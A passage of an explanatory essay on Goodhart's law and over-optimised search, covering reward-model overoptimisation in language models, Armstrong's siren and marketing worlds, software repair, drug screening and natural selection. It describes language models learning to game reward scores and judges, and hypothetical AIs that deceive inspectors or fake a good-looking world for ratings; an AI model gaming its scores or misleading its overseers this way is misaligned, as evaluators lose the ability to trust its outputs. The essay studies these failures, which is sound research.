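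Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search reaches candidates so unusual that the old relationship between score and true value no longer holds. The shopping list of pure salt and Yudkowsky's cases of edge instantiation are examples. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as especially worrying because the relationship can change abruptly and with little warning.

Causal Goodhart is a confusion of correlation with cause. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as intervening on a measure that has no causal effect on the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

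Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody else who exploits the measure for their own purposes, like the rat catchers.

The size of the search matters most for the regressional and extremal forms. The regressional shortfall grows with n, as the normal example showed, and a search that tries few candidates may never reach the extreme ones. Causal mistakes don't need a large search, since someone can make one by padding a single essay. Adversarial failures depend mainly on how capable and motivated the other party is, though a rat catcher who tries many tricks is also searching.

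Only some forms of Goodhart's law can produce the harmful high scorers in the third premise. Under regressional Goodhart with independent errors, the chosen solution tends to be worse than its score suggests, but on average it is no worse than a random choice. The argument for harm therefore depends on the other forms, and mostly on extremal Goodhart when the concern is the size of the search.

### Catastrophic Goodhart and KL penalties

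AI developers have a standard precaution against errors in the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. They then train a language model to get high scores from the reward model. Since the reward model is most reliable on the sort of text it has seen, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The quantity they maximise is

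E[U] − β × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the original model's. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting a model's KL divergence from the original model can fail completely as a precaution when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some model reaches the score within the limit, yet its true value is essentially no higher than the original model's.

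A model can raise its average score substantially with little KL divergence by behaving normally nearly all the time. Suppose the original model's scores follow the t-distribution used above. A new model acts exactly like the original in 99.99% of cases, and in the other 0.01% it produces one of the very rare outputs that score above 100,000. Its average score rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0024, because the formula weights the change in those outputs' probability by how often the new model produces them. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a KL divergence of at least 112.

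Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but they prove that the gain is again lost, leaving the new model about as useful as the original. The result would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense only if something else made those rare outputs very damaging.

They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty makes expected true value grow without bound if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit. In practice, the outcome therefore depends on which kind of error real reward models have.

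Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, called Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process) with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a language model with Starling alone. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. They then used an optimisation method to search for text that Starling rated unusually highly. The best sequence they found was too improbable for a model to exploit, because using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

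This is decent evidence that those two models had light-tailed errors, but the tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, because nobody could observe true value. A better method might also find higher scores among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that bad models exist within the KL limit, not that training will find them. They thought it more likely that, with a weak penalty, both the score and the divergence would keep growing.

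Capping the score would prevent the infinite rewards, but a cap can also cause harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program. Actual financial returns are heavy-tailed, so capped rewards would not penalize a ruinous loss more than a large one.

The search method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that taking the best of n outputs avoids the severe form of the problem for a range of moderately heavy tails. A thousand samples will rarely include an output with a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing, whereas a trained model could learn to produce it. This limits how extreme the winning score can get, but heavy-tailed errors can still decide which output wins, so the winner may not be good.

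### Measured curves of score against true value

The theory does not settle what happens with real scores, which researchers have measured mostly with language models. Gao and colleagues did the first careful study in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for true value. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then selected answers by proxy score and scored those answers with the gold model.

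The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n selection, the gold score fitted

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here α represents the initial gain and β the damage from pushing further. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly with n (it is 2.4 at a thousand samples and 3.2 at 60,000), searching ten times as many samples makes only a modest difference. The team worked out the formula using up to a thousand samples, and it held when they tested it at 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data each delayed or reduced the damage.

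Independent normal errors can't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value are linked, because the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. Both explanations support the view that the third premise depends on how errors relate to true value, not just on their size. But the gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment couldn't detect mistakes that it shared with the people whose preferences it had learned.

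More recent work has linked the peak to the quality of the score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They took the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the idealised version of this law, doubling the gain achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should grow only as log M. People who search harder without a matching improvement in the score increasingly risk passing the peak.

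Not every imperfect score produces this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that overrates every candidate by the same amount. Such a score still ranks the candidates perfectly, so a larger search never hurts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, that true value changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when researchers trained language models directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

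The pattern also appears when developers use language models' marks as scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. An inexpensive judge, GPT-4o mini, marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the model learned from those marks. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, both judges' marks rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's mark then peaked at 31% and began to decline, while the training judge's mark climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's mark fell more than 21 points from its peak.

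Yang and colleagues note that greater strictness alone would lower a judge's whole curve without changing its shape, so it can't explain the divergence. They can't rule out that the stronger judge became less accurate as the answers changed. But they found that the answers became more uniform and template-like, which is consistent with a model learning to satisfy general criteria such as "well-organized" regardless of the question. Scoring each step on a random selection of the criteria reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

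The medical model mostly lost part of an earlier gain, but *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a worse result for a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the share of correct answers on 84 test questions fell from a half to a third. On a larger set of 320 questions, the model at the end of training got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously gotten wrong. Meanwhile, its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked had risen from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1.

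## Why a larger search is more likely to meet a rare disaster

The legal model got worse because training pushed many of its answers in the same bad direction. A search can also go wrong because of a single candidate so rare that a shorter search would almost certainly have missed it. The fourth premise, that the search is strong enough to reach the harmful candidates, therefore depends partly on how many candidates the search examines.

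Suppose a share p of all candidates are harmful, and a search draws n candidates independently at random. Each draw misses the harmful ones with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When n is much smaller than 1/p, this chance is roughly np, so drawing ten times as many candidates makes the risk about ten times as large. The chance passes one half at about n = 0.69/p and approaches certainty as n grows further. In the shopping example, a thousand random lists had about a 0.1% chance of including one of the 31 dangerous ones, but a million would have a 60% chance.

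Meeting a harmful candidate does no damage unless the search also returns it, so its score matters as well.

### A worked example

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is a disaster, with a score of 6 and a true value of −100. Every other candidate's true value equals its score, and those scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is then correct for 99.999% of candidates, and a designer who checked a few hundred would probably find no errors.

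| Candidates tried | Chance of meeting a disaster | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.1 | −6.0 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 5.4 | −62 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 6.0 | −99.9 |
| 10,000,000,000 | almost 100% | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Up to a million candidates, an ordinary candidate almost never scores above 6, so a disaster wins whenever the search meets one. If P is the chance of meeting a disaster and M is the expected highest score among n ordinary candidates, the winner's expected true value is very nearly

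(1 − P) × M − 100 × P

With 1,000 candidates, P is 1.0% and M is 3.24, which gives 3.21 − 1.00, or about 2.2.

An intermediate n is best because the benefit of searching grows slowly while the risk grows in proportion to n. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises M, the expected best score, by 0.73, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.61. Over the same steps, the expected loss from disasters rises from 0.1 to 1.0 and then to 9.5. The best stopping point is about 300 candidates. At that point, one more candidate raises M by about 0.001 and adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing about 100, which is an expected loss of about 0.001. If disasters were ten times rarer, the best n would be about 2,600.

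The people running the search might not notice that they had searched too many candidates. With 10,000 candidates, nine searches in ten return something worth almost 4, which is better than a search of 300 usually finds. A team that ran five such searches would have a 61% chance of seeing only results this good.

The last row of the table depends on how high the disasters score. About one ordinary candidate in a billion scores above 6, so ten billion draws will usually include several that beat every disaster. If disasters scored 3 instead of 6, one ordinary candidate in 740 would outscore them, and the chance of a disaster winning would never exceed 0.3%, however large the search. So a larger search is more dangerous only while the disasters outscore the best ordinary candidates it is likely to find. That is always the case in the shopping example, because no list can outscore the packet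 of salt.

The formula also assumes independent random draws. The hill-climber reached the salt in fewer than 1,300 checks because each step took it closer, so for a guided search, a risk estimate based on the number of candidates tried can be far too low. Yudkowsky's measure of search pressure is more useful. The disasters in the example make up practically all of the top 1 in 100,000 candidates by score, or about 17 bits. Any method that reaches that part of the ranking will probably return a disaster, whether it gets there through a million random draws or a few hundred well-chosen steps.

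### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, applied similar reasoning to a far larger space, the set of all possible futures for the world. He considered proposals in which people, or an AI acting for them, search these futures and choose one to bring about. Whoever chooses has *inspection criteria*, which include their values, where they look, the summaries they rely on and any tricks for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are much simpler than a whole future, so a future can contain a great deal that they don't cover.

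Armstrong began with a malicious AI that can only show people possible futures and the steps that would produce each one. The people then decide whether to go ahead. The AI has to do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show. It would look for a *siren world*, one that inspectors find irresistible and that contains as much suffering as possible where they won't look. Armstrong imagined one that might fool him. It would seem strange and a little frightening at first, then reward closer study, until the inspector felt that it was teaching him what a good life is.

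He then argued that the malicious AI is unnecessary. Any future it could design is already among the possible futures, so a search that ranks all of them by the inspection criteria will come across it even if nobody wants to deceive the inspectors. Similarly, a program that printed every possible page of text would eventually print a convincing false confession without anyone intending to frame someone.

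This step is sound for an exhaustive search, but it shows only that siren worlds exist in the space. A clever designer can deliberately target a future that makes up a tiny share of the possibilities, while a random search has only the chance given by np of finding one. One commenter on the post objected that an unconstrained search would find neither a siren world nor a very good one, because there are too many futures to consider. The commenter thought the real danger was an AI that people had built to find whatever they would rate highest, since they would in effect be asking it to design a deceptive future. The risk of such a guided search depends on how highly ranked a future it can find rather than on how many futures it examines.

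Armstrong conceded that good futures may well outnumber siren worlds. It is probably easier for people to be happy than to be miserable while convincingly pretending to be happy, and a siren world needs both the suffering and everything that hides it. If so, someone who chose at random among the futures that passed inspection would be more likely to get a good one. When another commenter argued that siren worlds are rarer than good ones because they are more complex, Armstrong agreed that they are rare but said they are a threat only because they score so high.

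Armstrong gave a second reason for concern that doesn't depend on hidden evil. A *marketing world* is a future that ranks extremely high for seeming good to the inspectors, and any harm in it is a side effect. He imagined two superintelligent AIs competing for a high rating from an outside observer. One looks after a world of independent, happy people. The other runs a world of human-like puppets and controls everything they do and appear to feel, so skilfully that the observer can't tell. The second AI can raise its rating at any point by changing how the puppets behave, while the first has to accept that its people have other things to do than show they are happy.

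According to Armstrong, adding more checks doesn't solve this. Goodhart's law applies to the whole inspection process. If people filter the futures with a summary measure, then an automated check, then a quick look of their own, the search selects for futures that pass all three.

Marketing worlds are the stronger half of his case because they need very little coincidence. A siren world has to be terrible and also look wonderful, whereas a marketing world only has to look as good as possible. One commenter who found the idea plausible suggested that as a world gets closer to perfect, real improvements become harder to find, while exploiting an inspector's bias stays about as easy. But a marketing world may not be terrible, and the same commenter pointed out that the best-looking world might still be very good, just not the best.

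Another commenter thought marketing worlds were implausible because the things people value are closely connected. If engineers optimise a car for speed and efficiency, they will get an aerodynamic car without asking for one. Similarly, a society chosen for its freedom, education and fair distribution of wealth would probably have little crime. Armstrong answered that an AI choosing between real liberty and a more impressive appearance of liberty would pick the appearance. The objection is a good one for qualities that help to produce whatever the inspectors measure, as aerodynamics does for speed, but it is much weaker for qualities that are hard to provide and easy to fake.

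### The dispute over proportions

One commenter questioned whether a smaller search is any safer. If we divide all the worlds that pass a broad inspection into small pieces, each piece contains, on average, the same proportion of acceptable worlds as the whole. Someone who searches only one piece should therefore do no better, unless some further assumption makes the pieces they search better than average.

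Armstrong replied that the result depends on whether the search finds even one member of each class. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. He suggested searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds at random. With 10¹⁰¹ draws, the search finds about ten acceptable worlds on average and has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one. Its chance of finding a siren or marketing world is one in 10¹⁹. With 10¹²⁰ draws, that chance would be 63%, and any such world it found would rank first.

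The commenter was right about the pool of candidates, because disasters in the worked example make up one candidate in 100,000 on average, whether the search draws a hundred candidates or a million. If somebody picked one of the drawn candidates at random, the size of the search wouldn't affect the chance of picking a disaster. But Armstrong was right about the winner, because the search returns the candidate with the highest score, and a single disaster in the pool is enough for it to return one. The chance that the pool contains a disaster rises from 0.1% with a hundred candidates to almost 100% with a million.

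The commenter accepted this clarification, then asked why the highest-scoring worlds should be any worse than the others. In a simple model where score and true value are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the highest-scoring one is on average as good as one chosen at random. The commenter thought even this model was pessimistic, since people design the score to track what they want. Another commenter similarly argued that even if the score and true value peak in different places, true value isn't necessarily low at the score's peak, which may still be the best bet available.

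Armstrong's answer was that effort spent on one thing is unavailable for another. If people want apples but the score counts bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later built this assumption about shared resources into their model, and Armstrong's argument has the same limits as that model. A larger search makes a rare high scorer easier to find, but something other than the search's size has to make that high scorer bad.

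The argument also depends on how rare good candidates are compared with bad ones. Let g be the share of candidates good enough to use, and p the share that score high but are harmful. A random search needs several times 1/g draws to be fairly sure of finding a good candidate, but must make far fewer than 1/p draws to avoid the harmful ones. It can do both only if p is much smaller than g. In Armstrong's illustration, the two limits are 20 orders of magnitude apart, so a search can easily stay between them.

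Suppose instead that one candidate in a thousand is good, and one in a hundred is harmful but scores higher than the good ones. A search of 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding a good one, but it will almost certainly find a harmful one too, and the harmful one would be chosen, so no search size is satisfactory. A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that the space of futures might be like this. Futures containing an AI with a small mistake in its values could look excellent to inspectors, and people seem more likely to build such an AI than one with no mistakes. Bad worlds would then be common in the search, and stopping early would not help. This is a serious objection to Armstrong's numbers, but it gives more reason to share his worry about searching through futures.

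At the other extreme, a random search is safe in practice if harmful high scorers are so rare that no feasible search comes near 1/p draws. With Armstrong's figures, even a machine as fast as the one in the shopping example, running since the Big Bang, would almost certainly have found neither a siren world nor an acceptable one. He made up the figures to show how search size matters, and nobody knows the real ones.

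Another reader compared choosing a search size to pressing a button that has a one in five million chance of killing whoever presses it and otherwise does nothing. Each extra future inspected is like another press, with a small chance of a siren world and some chance of a future better than the best so far. The reader concluded that people should press a limited number of times, which matches the worked example. The right number depends on p, which is hard to estimate when nobody has seen a case.

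Armstrong was partly inspired by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to define what is good through a hypothetical process of human reflection. Christiano objected in the comments that his proposal used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not to look for good worlds. He also saw no clear reason to make the search more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an equally good evaluation requires people to have largely solved the problem of specifying their values.

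Years later a reader asked him whether these scenarios were an argument for modelling uncertainty and preferences carefully, rather than against optimising. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

### Two spaces that researchers have measured

Researchers have counted good and bad candidates in some spaces smaller than the space of possible futures, which nobody can count. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two programs, SPR and Prophet, that repair faulty software automatically. Each generates possible patches, runs the patched software on a set of tests and accepts the first patch that passes them all. A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only some of what the software has to do.

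The study used 69 real defects from eight open-source projects. For 45 of them, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch, and no space contained more than four correct patches for any defect. Wrong patches that passed all the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. The exception was the programming language PHP, where the ratio was typically in the tens and the project had at least ten times as many tests as any other. When bad candidates that pass are so much more common than good ones, no range of search sizes is safe.

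Long and Rinard then enlarged each search space to contain about 12 or 13 times as many patch templates. On the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one space, Prophet's results changed as follows.

| Result over 24 defects | Standard space | Largest space |
|---|---|---|
| Space contains a correct patch | 19 | 24 |
| First patch to pass is correct | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passes before the correct one | 4 | 11 |
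| Prophet runs out of time with a correct patch in the space | 0 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more defects, yet Prophet found correct patches for nine fewer. Wrong patches that passed before the correct ones were tried explain only part of this decline, because Prophet also hit its 12-hour limit more often. Another difference from Armstrong's case is that Prophet stops at the first patch that passes instead of looking for the highest score, so its results depend on the proportion of correct patches and the order in which it tries candidates. Most of the wrong patches were probably just useless, although Long and Rinard cite earlier research in which accepted patches removed core features or introduced security holes.

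Drug discovery gives the opposite result. In a method called docking, a computer estimates how well each molecule in a virtual library would fit a target protein, and chemists then test some of the top-scoring molecules in the laboratory. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared a search of 99 million molecules with one of 1.7 billion for the same target, an enzyme called β-lactamase. The larger search doubled the share of tested molecules that worked and found more potent ones. It also found 50 times as many inhibitors, but much of that increase came from testing 1,521 molecules instead of 44. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* likewise found more potent molecules in a library of 2.6 billion than in one of 7 million, though the smaller search had led to only 34 laboratory tests.

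Rare scoring errors become more of a problem as these libraries grow. The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* notes that docking scores improve with the logarithm of library size, but that larger libraries are more likely to contain molecules that score well because of weaknesses in the scoring method. However, chemists test many high scorers instead of relying on the top one, and a molecule that doesn't work wastes little more than a test. In the worked example, if the rare candidates were worth 0 instead of −100, the best search size would rise from about 300 to nearly 7,000.

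## Natural selection as a search without foresight

Unlike software repair and drug discovery, where people set up the search and choose the scores, natural selection is a search that nobody set up. It is also much older, and biologists have studied its results for more than 150 years. A benevolent planner would have rejected many of those results. In one well-known case, biologists expected selection to make animals restrain themselves for the good of their group, but a later laboratory experiment produced a very different result.

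### Reproduction as the score

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variation affects how well individuals survive and reproduce. The biologist David Sloan Wilson names these three ingredients in a 1997 abstract in the University of Maryland reading list *Group Selection*. Together they make a search in which the candidates are genomes, mutation and sex supply new ones, and a genome's score is the number of surviving offspring it leaves compared with its rivals.

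A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences. Small advantages are still enough to move a population through this space. A variant that leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals can go from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations, if it survives the first few, when chance can easily eliminate it.

Pain, fairness and the survival of the species have no effect on the score unless they affect reproduction. Future effects don't count either, so a mutation that helps its carriers now but ruins the population in a thousand generations spreads just as fast as one with the same benefit and no later harm. Nobody set up this search, so it has no true value V in the sense used so far. Here, V can only stand for what an imaginary planner would have wanted.

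### A parasite and a selfish gene

Honey bee workers normally help raise the queen's young. If a worker lays her own eggs, other workers usually eat them, which biologists call policing. In *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) describe an exception in the Cape honey bee, where parasitic workers evade policing. These workers put their effort into their own offspring instead of helping the colony. Few of the young bees then become workers, and eventually the colony collapses. Each parasite benefits from laying eggs even while the colony that feeds them all is failing.

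Selection can also favour a gene that harms the animal carrying it. A male mouse with two different versions of a gene normally puts each version into half of his sperm. Some mice carry the t-allele, a *segregation distorter*, which means that it gets into more than half. According to Sinervo's lecture notes *Levels of Selection* (1997), 85–95% of the sperm from males with one copy carry the t-allele. Males with two copies are sterile.

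A simple model shows how far such a gene can spread. Let k be the share of a one-copy male's sperm that carry t, and suppose that mice mate at random and females pass the gene on normally. While t is rare, its frequency multiplies by about k + ½ each generation. With k = 0.85, that is growth of 35% per generation without any benefit to the mouse. As t becomes common, more males inherit two copies and leave no offspring. The two effects balance when the frequency of t is

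2k − 1

If males with one copy of t pass it to 85% of their offspring (k = 0.85), its equilibrium frequency is 0.70 and 49% of males are sterile. With k = 0.95, 81% would be sterile. If these males passed t to only half their offspring, as with an ordinary gene, k would be 0.5 and t would disappear.

The balance of 0.70 matches a calculation by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, but Sinervo reports that the frequency in real populations was only 0.36. He attributes the difference to mice living in small groups, usually with two males. Males with two copies of t are sterile, so if both males in a group have two copies, the group dies out and its copies are lost. At a frequency of 0.70, this would be true of about a quarter of randomly formed pairs of males. Selection among groups therefore removes some of the copies that selection among sperm adds. A model by van Boven and Weissing, also in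 the University of Maryland list, suggests that the strongest distorters may lose out because they do so much damage to the groups they invade. Distorters of moderate strength may then become the most common.

### Evolutionary suicide

*Evolutionary suicide* is the extreme case, in which selection among individuals favours a trait that drives the whole population extinct. This is possible because the trait can spread to every member before the population dies out.

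The clearest example that Rankin and colleagues give is the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells cooperate to build a fruiting body, a structure that releases spores. Some cells produce more spores than ordinary cells because they don't help build the non-spore parts. These cells can invade a population, destroy the cooperation it depends on, and drive it extinct.

The evidence is weaker for organisms other than microbes. The only other entry in the review's table that ends in collapse is a theoretical prediction about fish, in which selection favours large males although they are less fertile. Most of the harmful cases are milder. Plants competing for light, for example, put resources into height instead of seeds, which makes the whole stand less productive without destroying it. Male lizards that harass females can cause a population to decline.

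The shortage of examples is weak evidence that evolutionary suicide is rare, because populations that destroy themselves are no longer there to study. Rankin and colleagues leave open how common it is. The mechanism is sound in theory and has good evidence in bacteria, but nobody knows how many wild species have died out this way.

### Predators that breed less

Before the mid-1960s, several biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, thought that selection would usually prevent such disasters by leading predators to limit their own breeding before they exhausted their prey. The mechanism they proposed was *group selection*, selection among whole groups instead of among the individuals in them. Suppose foxes live in partly isolated groups. A group that breeds without limit eats all its rabbits and starves, while a group that holds back survives and sends colonists into the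 empty territory. Over time, the restrained groups should replace the others.

Restraint is hard to maintain within a group. If one fox raises fewer cubs, the rabbits it leaves are available to every fox nearby, including those that breed as fast as they can. The fast breeders leave more offspring, so restraint becomes rarer. Groups also last much longer than individuals, which gives the fast breeders many generations to spread before the group dies.

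Yudkowsky tells the story in Read the Sequences' *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, and gives the condition for restraint to spread as

C/B < F_ST

Here C is the number of offspring an animal loses by holding back, B is the number its neighbours gain as a result, and F_ST is the average relatedness between the animal and those neighbours. If a fox raises one cub fewer and its neighbours raise four more as a result, restraint spreads only when the fox's average relatedness to them is above a quarter, the relatedness of half-siblings.

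Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, and all-altruist groups do twice as well as all-selfish ones. When each group has 25 animals and migrants replace a fifth of those that die, altruists and selfish animals coexist. If the group size rises to 50, or the fitness loss to 6%, the whole population becomes selfish.

These conditions can occur, but they are demanding. John Maynard Smith and George Williams made a similar point in the 1960s, arguing, according to Sterelny's *Return of the group*, that the assumptions behind group selection look very implausible once stated openly. According to Yudkowsky, observation counted even more strongly against group selection, because real predators did not hold back and their populations crashed all the time.

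Sex ratios provide another test of group selection. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the subject compares a group in which each mother has two sons and two daughters with one in which each has one son and three daughters. The second group will have 50% more grandchildren, so selection among groups should favour more daughters. But when males are rare, each one fathers more young on average, so a mother who has only sons will have more grandchildren than her neighbours. This pushes the ratio back towards equality, and human births are close to half male.

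The entry also claims that nobody has found a definite group-level adaptation in any mammal. That may be right, but the mouse t-allele suggests that group selection can have a substantial effect in mammals without producing an adaptation.

### Wade's flour beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) created laboratory conditions that are rare in nature. Every 37 days, he selected whole populations of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, by their number of adults. In one treatment, the populations with the most adults founded the next generation of populations, and in another, those with the fewest did. He kept the descendants of different populations apart, so differences between populations could build up.

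Wade also kept a control series to measure the effect of selection among individuals within populations. The average population in that series fell from over 200 adults to nearly 50, which suggests that traits that benefited individual beetles reduced the size of their populations.

Group selection had a large effect within three or four generations. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that after nine rounds of selection, or about eleven months, populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size 20. If both treatments started at about the same size as the controls, selecting for large populations mostly kept them from shrinking.

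Wade lists several traits that changed: fecundity (the number of eggs females lay), development time, body weight and cannibalism. Goldsby and colleagues add that cannibalism was more common in the populations selected for small size and less common in those selected for large size.

In Yudkowsky's more dramatic retelling, the adult insects adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae," instead of restraining their breeding and living in peace with enough food for all.

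The data support his main point, that selecting for small populations increased cannibalism. They support the contrast with restrained breeding less well, because fecundity also changed and cannibalism was only one of several possible causes of the smaller populations. Cannibalism also wasn't new, so selection could strengthen an existing behaviour. Flinn and Campbell found that ordinary flour beetles eat their own species' eggs. Over four days, larvae ate 12 eggs, adult females seven and adult males two.

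The detail about female larvae appears to be a mistake. Wade's summary mentions cannibalism without singling out either sex, and neither Goldsby and colleagues nor later reviewers of the experiment describe a preference for females. If adults had mainly eaten females, the surviving beetles would have been disproportionately male, which would have been a striking result.

Other accounts make the same experiment sound much gentler. Sinervo writes that Wade succeeded in altering the beetles' "self-limiting capabilities", which a student could easily take to mean that the beetles laid fewer eggs.

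In the comment *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Wade's experiment supports group selection. The reader argued that it doesn't matter whether beetles keep their numbers low by cannibalism, provided that the prey survive. The reader is right that the experiment is good evidence that group selection can work, but it is also evidence against Wynne-Edwards's prediction of how animals would keep their numbers low.

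Selection within populations and selection among them both favoured cannibalism. Wade counted adults, so anything that stopped an egg from becoming an adult improved the score of a population in the small treatment. Laying fewer eggs would do this but reduce the beetle's own reproductive success, whereas eating another beetle's eggs gives the eater a meal and removes competitors for its own young. The populations probably also had variation in cannibalism for selection to act on, since Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) report in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* that strains of a closely related beetle differed in their rates of cannibalism for over two decades without any selection to maintain the difference.

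Wade's beetle experiment gives limited support to the fifth premise, that designers fail to foresee what a search will return. The support is limited because the biologists were predicting what happens in nature, not in Wade's jars, and someone who knew that flour beetles eat their eggs might have guessed the result. Yudkowsky blames the biologists' failure on their sense of how nature ought to look.

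### Muir's hens

William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that laid more eggs in the shared cages that farms use. In an article for ProSocial World, Wilson, who has defended group selection for decades, describes two ways of breeding them. One was to breed from the most productive hen in each cage. The other was to breed from every hen in the most productive cages.

According to Wilson, egg production fell when the best individual hens were chosen, although this method sounds more efficient because it excludes poor layers that happen to live in good cages. The chosen hens had laid more than their cagemates partly by bullying them, and their descendants inherited the aggression. After six generations the hens were plucking and killing one another. When Muir chose whole cages, production rose by 160% over six generations, and the birds were peaceful.

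Wilson advocates group selection and his article gives no death rates, so his account of the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect on survival than for its size. Goodnight (2005), who also defends group selection, independently lists Muir's 1996 study in the review *Multilevel selection* as one that found a significant response to choosing whole groups.

Some biologists object that the hens in each cage were siblings, so the result shows *kin selection*, in which a gene spreads by helping relatives who also carry it. Wilson replies that the hens were siblings under both methods, so kinship can't explain why the results differed. He accepts that kinship made selection among cages more effective, since it grouped aggressive hens in some cages and peaceful hens in others. The dispute is partly about words because, as Rankin and colleagues note, the mathematics of kin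 selection can also be read as group selection.

The hens resemble the earlier examples more closely than wild animals do, because Muir had a goal. In a shared cage, a hen could rank first by laying more eggs or by making her neighbours lay fewer, and eggs per hen, which had looked like a good measure of that goal, didn't distinguish between the two. It might have worked for hens living alone. The remedy was to score whole cages instead. Selection was still strong, but bullying now lowered the score.

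### The case for group selection

Wade's and Muir's results are typical of the laboratory evidence. Goodnight lists 12 laboratory studies or sets of studies, in beetles, plants, rats, chickens and communities of microbes, and all found a significant response to group selection. The responses were also larger than expected from the classical models.

He gives two main reasons. Early models broke up the successful groups each generation and assigned their members to new groups at random, which erased most of the differences between groups. Wade kept groups intact. The models also assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to a trait. But the size of a beetle population depends on how the beetles affect one another, and selection among individuals is poor at improving such interactions.

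Goodnight tested this by raising two species of flour beetle together and selecting whole communities for population size or for how many beetles emigrated. The communities responded to selection, but the differences between the selected lines disappeared when he separated the species. Adding unselected beetles of the missing species restored the differences in emigration but not those in population size. The response in population size therefore depended on genes in both species together, a combination that selection on individuals of one species could not have produced.

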